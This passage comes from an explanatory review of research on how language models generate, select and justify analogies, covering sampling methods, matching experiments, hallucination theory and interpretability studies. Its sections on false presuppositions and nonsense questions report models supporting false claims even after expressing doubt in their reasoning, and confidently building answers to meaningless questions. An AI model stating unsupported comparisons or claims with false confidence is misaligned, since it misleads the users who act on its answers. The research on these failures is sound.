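Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, training on examples can leave a model more varied than the text it is supposed to imitate. Some lost variety is also not worth keeping. On one programming test, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the fall in variety to narrowing among correct programs, and the rest to the disappearance of wrong ones.

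### Forcing variety

The easiest way to get an unusual source is to ask for one. Other methods change how the software draws each token. Suppose that after "Electric current is like" the candidates for the next token are "water" at 50%, "traffic" at 25%, "blood" at 15%, "sand" at 6% and "cheese" at 4%.

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k=2$, only "water" and "traffic" survive.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$. With $p=0.9$, "blood" survives as well.
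- Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leader's. With a fraction of 0.1 the bar is 5%, so only "cheese" goes.
- Top-nσ works on the raw scores, and keeps tokens within $n$ standard deviations of the highest.

All four rules only remove candidates, so any extra variety has to come from the temperature. The rules are useful because a high temperature makes nonsense more likely as well as unusual words, and the cut-off removes much of the nonsense.

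When a model is about to name the field of its analogy, entropy-gated resampling changes the next-token probabilities and draws again only if their entropy exceeds a threshold. The entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are about equally likely.

Shen, de Sousa and colleagues tested all of these on the five open models. GPT-4o-mini scored each analogy from 1 to 5 on whether its mapping was valid and the sentence made sense. The table shows the results for Phi-4-mini, averaged over the three datasets.

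| Method | Fields in ten answers | Variety score | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.3 | 0.41 | 4.28 |
| Request to be diverse | 3.3 | 0.54 | 3.96 |
| Top-k | 2.5 | 0.63 | 3.94 |
| Top-p | 2.5 | 0.62 | 3.95 |
| Top-nσ | 2.6 | 0.64 | 3.80 |
| Min-p | 2.5 | 0.54 | 4.16 |
| Entropy-gated resampling | 2.1 | 0.58 | 3.88 |

Every method lowered quality. Top-nσ had the highest variety score but reduced quality from 4.28 to 3.80. Half of the variety score measures wording, such as how many phrases the ten answers share, and the methods rank differently by number of fields. The simple request to be diverse produced the most fields, and it did so on average for all five open models, though it lowered quality by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Much of the variety from the other methods apparently came from rephrasing the same comparisons.

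The drop in score also depended heavily on the model. With top-k, Mistral-7B lost only about 0.1 points, while its number of fields rose from 1.97 to 2.27. With entropy-gated resampling, Gemma-2-9B lost more than one point. The researchers also reran G2, a method that adjusts the scores in light of the model's earlier answers. Its analogies scored about 1 out of 5 on every model, which is so low that it probably reflects a fault in the rerun.

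The table is limited evidence for a general relationship between variety and quality. The plain request ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the four cut-off methods at 1.5, with no plain run at 1.5, so the effect of the cut-offs can't be separated from that of temperature. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave all the quality scores, and it may share the raters' preference for the familiar and score unusual comparisons lower for being unusual. The items were sentences and metaphors, which have far fewer parts that can fail to correspond than a comparison meant to guide an engineering design. Larger models might lose less quality than these small ones did.

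A higher temperature doesn't fully undo the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2.0 with min-p as a safeguard, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues had more success by asking for five answers and the probability of each. In tests that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request did. Larger models gained more. It is unclear whether the method works as well for analogies, since the main experiments covered creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic training data.

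### What a distant source does to an idea

Analogies can be varied without being distant, because ten of them can come from ten neighbouring fields. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, chose sources at random instead of letting the model choose them. They drew 100 product-source pairs from ten everyday products, such as a backpack and a car, and 26 possible sources, such as an octopus and a hospital. In one condition, each idea had to turn a property of the source into a new feature of the product. In the other, there was no source, and each idea had to meet an unmet need of the product's users.

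Half of the 2,800 ideas came from 140 people and half from seven models. Four of the models were closed (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and three were open (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3). Nearly 900 members of the public rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment.

Originality rose with distance, which the researchers measured by comparing embeddings of the Wikipedia articles on the source and the product. Sneakers inspired by a sofa got extra cushioning, while a car inspired by an octopus got suction pads for parking on steep walls. People benefited from almost any source, which raised their average originality from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. Without a source, the models already scored higher than people, and they gained nothing overall from having one. The two highest scorers, o3 and Claude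 Sonnet 4, did show small gains with distant sources, of 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 in the most distant tenth.

More original ideas tended to be rated less feasible, with a correlation of -0.74, so differences in one rating account for more than half of the variation in the other. This correlation covers all 2,800 ideas, including the half that had no assigned source. It is evidence that people see original ideas as hard to build, wherever they come from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a distant source.

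The models also used their sources differently from people. Liu scored the 1,400 ideas with an assigned source from 1, for copying only an appearance, to 5, for copying only a mechanism. The models' ideas clustered toward the mechanism end and people's toward the appearance end. When asked to base a car on a pickle, for example, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while the models were more likely to suggest something like a coating with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Liu had also designed the study, so a second scorer would make this finding more secure.

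By the standards of structure-mapping, the capsules are the better analogy, but the raters thought structural ideas slightly harder to build. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Liu, Dubova and colleagues report that each extra point on the structure scale was associated with a feasibility rating 0.15 points lower for the models' ideas and 0.06 points lower for people's. This is unsurprising, because a surface feature such as green paint is easy to add. The more structural ideas scored slightly higher for usefulness, though.

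None of these ratings measures whether an analogy was valid, because the raters never saw the analogies. Before the rating began, o3 rewrote every idea as a short product description without the comparison, so that differences in style would not influence the raters. One original explained that a cactus collects moisture with its spines and stores it in its tissue, and that a backpack could do the same. The raters read only about a backpack that collects moisture from the air and stores it for drinking.

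A product can succeed even though the analogy behind it is wrong. Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps might invent a backpack with a water bag in it. Camels' humps store fat, but the backpack would work, and raters who saw only the backpack would probably call it feasible and useful. A sound analogy can also lead to a product that nobody knows how to manufacture.

### Whether distant analogies are wrong more often

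The evidence is thin and mixed. In the study by Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, quality fell as variety rose, but the researchers did not measure how far each source was from its target. Shen, Druckmann and Zou had a model score both that distance and the structural depth of each mapping. Analogies from their own method scored between 6.8 and 7.5 for distance, compared with 2.3 to 3.4 for solutions that the models found without any instruction about domains. Structural depth was about the same, so if the scores are right, the method more than doubled distance without reducing depth. But a mapping with plenty of structure can still support a false inference, as in the example of the cut pipe and the cut wire.

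A direct test would keep the model and the target the same, vary the distance of the source, and have specialists who know both fields mark each mapping as valid or invalid. None of these studies did that, so they don't provide an error rate for distant analogies or a comparison with near ones. Reasoning alone doesn't settle which kind is more error-prone either. A distant pair gives the model less shared material to build a mapping from, but a near pair has more surface matches that can mislead it, as with the crane and the lift.

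A comparison's familiarity may matter more than the distance of its source. Time has very little in common with a river, but people have compared the two for so long that most readers know what the comparison is useful for. Physics teachers know where the comparison between electric current and water fails. Telling a model to avoid the usual sources loses the benefit of this experience. A new comparison from a neighbouring field is also untested, and may need as much scrutiny as one from a distant field.

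## Matching a source to a problem: finding every parallel and rejecting too few

After a language model suggests an unusual source, someone has to decide whether it fits the problem. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) compares how business students and eight language models do this. Even with a hint to look for a parallel, the students missed most of the useful ones, but they were usually right when they accepted one. Given the same hint, nearly all the models accepted every useful parallel, but many also accepted useless ones.

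### Retrieval, mapping and matching

Retrieval is the search for possible sources. People search their memories, while a language model draws on its training data and sometimes on a database, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) explains. Mapping pairs the parts of one source with the parts of the target. Matching is deciding which of several candidate sources, if any, fits the target.

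Sen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that makes drones and is considering renting them out. Customers would pay by the flight hour, and the company would own and maintain the drones. A manager may think first of razors and blades, because that business also uses a durable product to bring in a stream of later payments. A less obvious source is Rolls-Royce, which charges for its jet engines by the hour.

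| | Razors and blades | Rented drones | Jet engines by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the durable product? | The customer | The maker | The maker |
| What does the customer keep paying for? | New blades | Hours of flight | Hours of use |
| What does wear do to the maker's profit? | Raises it, because worn blades lead to sales | Lowers it, because the maker pays for repairs | Lowers it, for the same reason |

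Both sources are easy to retrieve once someone has mentioned them, and both can be mapped onto the drones, but they lead to opposite advice. A razor company profits when blades wear out, so a drone company that copied it might neglect durability and have to pay for the repairs itself. The engines are the better match because use, wear and profit are connected in the same way as they are for the drones.

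The problem can also be put in terms of networks of causes and effects. Let $G_T$ be the true network for the target, $g_T$ the decision-maker's imperfect picture of it, and $g_i$ their picture of source $i$. If $d$ measures how far apart two networks are, a source is worth borrowing from only if

$$d(g_i, G_T) < d(g_T, G_T)$$

and the best match is the source with the smallest $d(g_i, G_T)$. Unfortunately, nobody facing a new problem knows $G_T$. They can only compare each source with $g_T$, so a misunderstanding of the target can make a bad source look good.

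### Two stories and two problems

The experiment adapts a famous 1980 experiment in which the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue. Participants had first read about a general attacking a fortress whose roads were mined to explode under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups that arrive from several directions at once. The medical problem can be solved in the same way, with weak beams from several directions. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reports that few people used the story unprompted, but that in one of the experiments everyone solved the problem when told to use the story as a hint.

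That design tests retrieval and mapping, but participants given only one story don't have to choose between sources. Sen and colleagues therefore used two stories and two business problems. They rewrote the tumour problem and its solution as one of the stories.

| Story | Shared causal structure | Business problem |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor aims several beams at a tumour from different angles, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. | Split and converge | A coastal factory needs supplies. Ships are too expensive, and neither road nor rail can carry everything. |
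| Rescued sailors said that dolphins had pushed them to land. Dolphins push swimmers in all directions, but only the sailors who reached land lived to tell the story. | Survivorship bias | Employees who completed a voluntary course reported 23% higher productivity. The company made the course compulsory, and productivity fell by 8%. |

The analogy with the beams suggests splitting the supplies between road and rail. The analogy with the dolphins suggests that the course looked good because employees who found it useless had dropped out.

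The 199 students, from a French business school, read and summarized both stories and then had six minutes to solve one of the problems. The researchers told 92 of them that they could use one of the stories and gave the other 107 no hint. Each of the eight models attempted each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering: o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The others were GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B.

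GPT-5 then checked whether each answer contained the right causal structure. In an earlier round, its verdicts had agreed with human coders' on 82% of the students' answers and up to 93% of the models'. With the hint, 9% of students solved the factory problem (6% without it) and 37% solved the staff-training problem (20% without it). The reasoning models solved 60% to 100% with the hint.

A solver can find the right answer without using either story, so the researchers also asked each student and model which stories they had used. They scored the replies with two measures:

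$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right stories claimed}}{\text{all stories claimed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right stories claimed}}{\text{all right stories}}$$

With the hint, the students had a precision of 0.70 to 0.75 and a recall of 0.20 to 0.40. The models had a recall close to 1.0, except for Mistral 7B, which scored zero on both measures.

### What accepting both stories would score

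A responder could achieve a recall of 1.0 without reading the problem, by claiming both stories on every trial. Since each trial has one right story and one wrong one, half of the claims would be right, for a precision of 0.5. Claiming stories at random would also give an average precision of 0.5, but with lower recall.

The full counts for GPT-4 are in an earlier version of the study by Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, which ran GPT-4 60 times, half of them with the hint. These are the results with the hint:

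| Responder and story | Right, claimed | Right, not claimed | Wrong, claimed | Wrong, not claimed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, beams | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Students, dolphins | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, beams | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accepting both every time | all | none | all | none | 0.50 | 1.00 |

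GPT-4 accepted a story as a match in 59 of 60 possible cases, so its scores are almost exactly those of a responder who accepts everything, and they are no evidence that it could tell the stories apart. The preprint also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.67 or more and the students 0.51 or less. But accepting both stories every time also scores 0.67, so F1 is a poor measure of matching here.

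The students did tell the stories apart, though the evidence is stronger for the dolphin story than for the beam story. Guessing would produce a split as good as their 18 to 6 on the dolphins no more than about one time in a hundred, and one as good as their 12 to 6 on the beams about one time in ten.

Twelve students with the hint claimed the beams story for the factory problem, but only four solved it. Precision in this table therefore shows whether people chose the right story, but shows little about how well they used it.

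### Why the hint helped reasoning models

The published article gives most of the models' precision scores as ranges. Most scores were near zero without the hint. When given the hint, the reasoning models improved the most, in some cases to 0.9, and only Grok 3 mini outperformed the students.

Part of this jump comes from how the scores are calculated. In the preprint, GPT-4 without a hint never cited either story, although 14 of its 15 answers to the training problem contained the right explanation. Its precision was therefore zero divided by zero, which the preprint records as zero. That score doesn't show that GPT-4 made bad matches, because a model can solve a problem directly without mentioning a story.

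A precision of 0.9 shows real discrimination, since accepting everything can't give more than 0.5. A likely explanation is that the hint makes the model consider the stories, and a reasoning model can then work out what causes what in each one before answering. A model that answers at once has to choose a story as it writes, and may then stick with it. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the reasoning models also differed from the others in size, age and training.

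Some of the published scores are hard to interpret. The article reports that Mistral 7B had zero recall but an overall accuracy of 80% to 100%, and attributes the high accuracy to the model correctly rejecting wrong stories. But half of the pairings in the design are right, so a model that misses all of them can't be more than 50% accurate. The researchers may have counted a story as right only when the model's own answer contained that story's causal structure. A model that rarely solved the problems would then have had few right stories to miss. The preprint's counts are easier to check, but they cover only GPT-4 and the students.

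### Coherent answers from the wrong story

The researchers also examined the answers that applied the wrong story after a hint, 82 of them from the models, and sorted the mistakes into two kinds. Surface mistakes rely on a shared word or object. For example, the "targeted beams" of the medical story became "targeted training programs", and the dolphins led GPT-4 to propose underwater drones for carrying the factory's goods. Structural mistakes carry over a pattern of causes that doesn't explain the problem. These made up 50% to 100% of the reasoning models' mistakes, a larger share than among the students or the other models.

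The reasoning models often used the beams to argue that a single approach doesn't suit everyone. The doctor divides a strong beam to avoid damaging healthy tissue, so by analogy the company should give each department its own course to avoid wasting many people's time. This doesn't explain why the pilot had looked so successful, which was the question, though each step makes sense and separate courses might even be a good idea. The important fact is that employees could quit, so the 23% came only from those who had stayed.

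Sen and colleagues attribute such answers partly to a "demand effect", in which a model treats the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy. A model that is good at finding shared structure can nearly always find some if it describes both sides generally enough. For example, "treating everything the same way does harm" fits both beams and training courses, but it would also fit school lunches. Longer reasoning can make the argument more consistent without making the model check whether another explanation fits the facts better.

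The experiment can't fully separate this effect from poor judgment, because one of the two stories always fitted and the hint implied that one did. A third condition in which neither story fitted would have shown whether the models could reject both.

The distinction between surface and structural mistakes is also unclear. The published article uses the argument against a single approach as its main example of a structural mistake. In the preprint, GPT-4 made almost the same argument, and Puranam and colleagues listed it as a surface mistake. That answer also said that in the pilot "those who felt it wouldn't benefit them could opt out", which is most of the correct explanation. GPT-4 therefore identified the fact that mattered despite using the wrong story. The comparison with beams might do no harm to a manager who read the whole answer.

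### Evidence from other models

The experiment uses only two problems, so it covers very few matching decisions, however many times each model repeats them. The article acknowledges that 16 runs of one model are much less informative than 16 different people. The radiation problem is also so well known that it was probably in the models' training data. The students were beginners in strategy, and experienced managers might accept or reject different analogies.

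Other tests from the same period found a similar weakness. In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models of early 2024 to rank five stories by how analogous they were to a sixth. One shared the sixth story's deeper causal pattern but had different characters. Another had similar characters and events but lacked the pattern. GPT-4 ranked the superficially similar story above the true analogy in 12 of 16 sets, and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked it second in 14 sets, behind a near copy of the sixth story.

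Stable Beluga, a small model, mostly ranked the stories in the order it received them. The true analogy always came second in that fixed order, which would explain why the model seemed to do better, ranking it second in 11 sets.

Success on a story test isn't proof of structural matching. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used 18 problems in which people chose between a true and a false analogy. People were right 84.7% of the time. A program that only compared embeddings from BERT, an older language model, was right on 78% of the problems without building any mapping. Different problems were hard for people and for the program, so the two probably succeeded for different reasons. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a larger set of stories on which models do well when surface similarity and structure support the same answer,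 and do poorly when the analogy isn't visible on the surface.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Sen and colleagues with the models of late 2026. The closest test is *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which has items built around 25 abstract patterns, such as recursion, bottlenecks and tiling. A model sees a picture and four stories, and has to choose the story with the same pattern as the picture. For example, a picture of identical storage cubbies goes with a story that keeps repeating one sentence template.

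The researchers also split the task into two steps. The model first labelled the picture and each story in separate requests, choosing from four named patterns. A simple program then picked the story whose label matched the picture's. Guessing on the direct choice would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Direct choice | Labels first, then match | Direct choice when the model had labelled everything correctly |
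|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.1% | 89.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 70.0% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7% | 66.2% | 41.6% |

The last column covers only the questions on which the model correctly named the pattern in the picture and in all four stories. GPT-5.5 still chose the wrong story on about a quarter of these, so recognizing each pattern separately was not enough to match them reliably. But the newer model from each company did far better than the older one, and later models may well have improved further.

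Labelling first helped all four models, which fits the idea that reasoning models benefit from analysing each story before they choose. But only the labelling step gave the models a list of patterns to look for, so the list may account for some of the gain. Many of the pictures were also ambiguous. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, it chose the intended pattern alone for only 39%. On those clearer pictures, GPT-5.5 still improved from 79.3% to 97.6% by labelling first.

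The patterns in these stories often lie in how the story is told rather than in what causes what, so the task is quite unlike choosing a business model. Because one of the four stories is always right, as in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, this benchmark doesn't test whether a model can reject all four.

Asking a second model to check a match may not help if models tend to make the same mistakes. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogies between proverbs and reports that when models answer wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong option. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, more than half of the wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option. The paper compares this with one third, the share if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. But if ten models each pick one of three options at random, the most popular option gets about 49% of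 the choices on average, so the Amharic result is weak evidence of a shared mistake.

### Developing a source and rejecting one

These results need not conflict with those of Liu, Dubova and colleagues, whose models carried over mechanisms more than people did. Those models had to develop whatever source they received, and could not reject a pickle as a source for car design. The ability to find a useful mechanism in an unlikely source might make bad sources harder to reject, because the model can find a plausible connection for almost any of them.

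Sen and colleagues suggest having models propose analogies and people select among them, because using a false analogy can harm a company at least as much as missing a good one. Their experiment gives this plan only limited support. GPT-4 accepted nearly every pairing, so students choosing from its selections would have faced almost the same decisions as before. If they judged as they had on their own, they would still have rejected most of the right stories. They might do better with a written mapping, but the researchers did not test that.

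A model could still help by retrieving sources that people wouldn't think of. The experiment didn't test this either, because everyone had just read both stories. Real decisions can also involve dozens of candidates, which makes selection harder. With the hint, the students accepted 33% of the right pairings and 13% of the wrong ones. If those rates held when there were ten candidates and only one fitted, about 22% of the analogies they accepted would be right, compared with 10% for a responder who accepted all ten.

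## Why the model states a weak comparison with confidence

A request such as "Explain double-entry bookkeeping as if it were a thunderstorm" implies that a good comparison exists. A model could answer that a storm separates equal amounts of positive and negative charge, just as bookkeeping enters every transaction as an equal debit and credit. Both statements are true, but the comparison wouldn't help a beginner record a sale. Saying that a thunderstorm is a poor analogy for bookkeeping might be more useful, but models tend to make the comparison anyway, in the same confident tone they would use to compare an electric circuit to plumbing.

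No experiment appears to have followed a weak analogy from such a request to the confident answer. The explanation has to combine results from neighbouring tasks:

| Step in the explanation | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Models go along with what a request assumes | Tests with false facts and nonsense questions | That they do the same when no good analogy exists |
| Training and grading reward an answer over "I don't know" | A proof about base models and a survey of ten benchmarks | That the same pressure applies to analogies |
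| A model can answer although it has handled the relation badly | Experiments on four-term analogies and short stories, in small models | That long comparisons between distant fields fail in the same way |
| The stated analogy may not be what produced the answer | Experiments on school mathematics | That this also happens with advice and explanations |

### Requests that assume too much

Someone who asks "Why does cutting a wire drain the battery?" assumes that it does. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how models respond to assumptions like this. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each one into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two sizes of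 Qwen 3, and GPT-OSS 20B.

With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five wordings. When told to write an article, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points but made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their mistakes sounded more definite.

Of the five, the demand for an article is the most similar to a request for an analogy, because in both cases the user wants a finished text. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a user who demands an article in favour of a claim has asked for agreement. A model that complies may be following instructions without having misjudged the claim. The words "as if it were" are similarly ambiguous, because they can be read as an invitation to pretend.

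Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning contained expressions of doubt. In most of those cases, the model then made small errors while gathering support and built on them until it reached a coherent and confident conclusion. This is direct evidence that doubt in the reasoning can disappear from the answer, but it covers only factual claims and two open models.

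None of these requests tested analogies. Studies of false presuppositions generally deal with factual errors. For example, the scoring instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) give the judge both the false assumption and the correct information. The thunderstorm request has no such correction. Specialists would have to agree that no useful comparison exists, and they might disagree depending on what the comparison was for.

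### Questions that make no sense

The nearest available test is BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions by Peter Gostev that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in meaningless ways. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Three models judged whether each answer clearly rejected the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%.

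This behaviour has changed quickly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Models newer than those tested may well object more often.

A model can notice the problem with a question and still get a low score. Ashita Orbis' independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, points out that an answer scores zero if it treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then responds to it. One question concerned the "fiduciary intensity" of a paragraph in a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring method around it. All three judges gave the answer zero. A keyword search found explicit signs of recognition in about 6% of the answers the judges had failed.

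The benchmark therefore measures whether a model's output plainly identifies a question as nonsensical, which is what matters to a user who might act on the answer. It is less informative about analogies, where the user has asked the model to treat an odd pairing as a metaphor, so a model could score very well and still write the thunderstorm comparison.

More reasoning often failed to help. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings for the same model and found that reasoning raised the score in 8 and lowered it in 11. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered one legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning, it began "This is a magnificent question" and constructed an answer. Arena suggests that training on problem-solving leads models to put extra effort into building an answer and less into checking whether the question warrants one. Longer answers may also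 make the objection harder to notice. Scores did tend to fall as answers grew longer, though the correlation was modest. Neither source tested its explanation by experiment.

Different models also treat similar answers as plausible. In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote questions about made-up physics, such as which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and other models gave highly consistent answers. A model can apparently pick out a plausible answer even when no correct one exists.

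Making models object more often can make them less useful. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering ordinary questions. A model that objected too readily to analogies would also reject unusual sources that could have proved useful.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training produces confident errors in two stages. The first is pretraining, which produces the base model. Suppose that the training text contains no errors, and divide all plausible outputs into a valid set $V$ and an erroneous set $E$. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate satisfies

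$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model's own probabilities would misclassify an output if they were used to judge whether it is valid. $\delta$ measures how badly those probabilities are calibrated, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. If a model's probabilities don't separate valid outputs from errors, the model will therefore produce errors.

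Birthdays are the clearest case, because nothing about a person reveals the date and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program could avoid such errors, though, by answering only from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know".

The second stage is the training that follows, which developers judge largely by benchmarks. On most of these, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

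They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing becomes

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain. The arithmetic shows what a good test-taker should do. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring, so they have not shown how much it would reduce hallucinations.

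### Analogies have no answer key

The proof applies only partly to analogies. $E$ can be any set of errors, including invalid analogies, but the proof requires a fixed division between valid and invalid outputs, and an analogy's validity depends on its use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their definition, which excludes errors that nobody can judge from the request and response alone.

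The theory counts an answer to an open-ended request as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so the comparison between a battery and a tap could pass. An earlier version of the theory is even less suitable because, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, it defines a fact as anything that belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from, with no separate notion of truth. Taken literally, that definition would make every analogy new to those documents a hallucination, including the good ones.

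The birthday argument doesn't apply to analogies either, because it depends on there being no pattern to learn. Anyone who understands pumps and batteries can work out that they correspond, even without having read the comparison. Under this theory, a model more likely writes a bad analogy because it is poor at distinguishing good mappings from bad ones. The low precision of most models in the matching experiment is consistent with this, but that experiment tested the stated choices of finished models, while the proof concerns the probabilities of base models.

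A model's probability for an answer means something different when many answers are acceptable. If a well-calibrated model gives a date of birth a probability of 0.9, it should be right about nine times in ten. If it gives "water" a probability of 0.9 after "Electric current is like", the number mostly reflects how often people make that comparison. A low probability might only mean that there are many other good comparisons.

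The argument about grading applies better to analogies. Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench did not use right-or-wrong scoring. Instead, a language model rates open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues read its instructions as suggesting that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A judge of analogies would probably also prefer a fluent comparison to a refusal. Because a judge may accept many different analogies, guessing one is more likely to succeed than guessing a birthday, which makes abstaining an even worse strategy.

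This is an inference, since nobody in these studies trained a model on analogies under different scoring rules. One could adapt the confidence threshold by asking the model for a comparison only if it is at least 90% sure that an electrician would accept every correspondence, with the electrician's judgment serving as the missing answer key.

### Analogies as parallelograms

Incentives can explain why a model answers, but not how it arrives at a bad comparison. Research on that question has mostly used much smaller analogies, of the form "kitten is to cat as chick is to what?" The parallelogram account, which psychologists proposed in 1973, treats each word as a point in space and each relation as the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", one takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

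$$D \approx C + (B - A)$$

Suppose one axis records how birdlike an animal is and the other how mature it is. If kitten is at (1, 1), cat at (1, 4) and chick at (6, 1), the missing word should be near (6, 4), where we would expect "chicken". Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions without such labels. The method is also weaker than this example suggests, because the calculated point is often closest to one of the three words in the question, and software then finds the expected answer only by excluding those words.

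Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 such problems to GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. They then asked 390 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how similar the two relations were in a large sample of the models' completions and in completions people wrote for an earlier study. Five of the six models scored slightly higher than people, by up to 0.18 points. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answers, so it came mainly from the weaker answers some people gave.

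Completions that formed a better parallelogram in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, tended to get higher ratings. Similarity between C and D alone did not explain the models' advantage. The link between parallelograms and people's ratings was much weaker in the internal representations of the four open models, at 0.03 to 0.09 compared with 0.19 for GloVe. The parallelogram therefore helps describe which word analogies people like, but there is little evidence that these models use it to find their answers. The description is also limited, because even after the researchers adjusted GloVe to form better parallelograms, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ratings, which accounts for about 6% of their variation.

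### Relations that models fail to apply

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for where models go wrong. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's hidden representations, and researchers can read them, block them or copy them from one place to another.

One of the problems was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", and the correct answer was "George Orwell". Lee and colleagues removed problems the model could answer without the first pair. They also kept only those for which the model correctly named both authors when asked directly, so the remaining errors weren't due to missing facts.

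When a model answered correctly, its representations of "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" usually contained information about the relation, "author of". When it answered wrongly, they still contained information about the people and books but often lacked information about the relation. This resembles an invalid analogy in which the model gets each fact right but connects the facts badly.

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the wrong answers. They first replaced the opening pair with one from a problem the model had solved, such as another book and its author. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the representation of the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as". Researchers call this kind of copying "patching".

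| Share of errors corrected | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, among the errors that remained | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By either repair, among all errors | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

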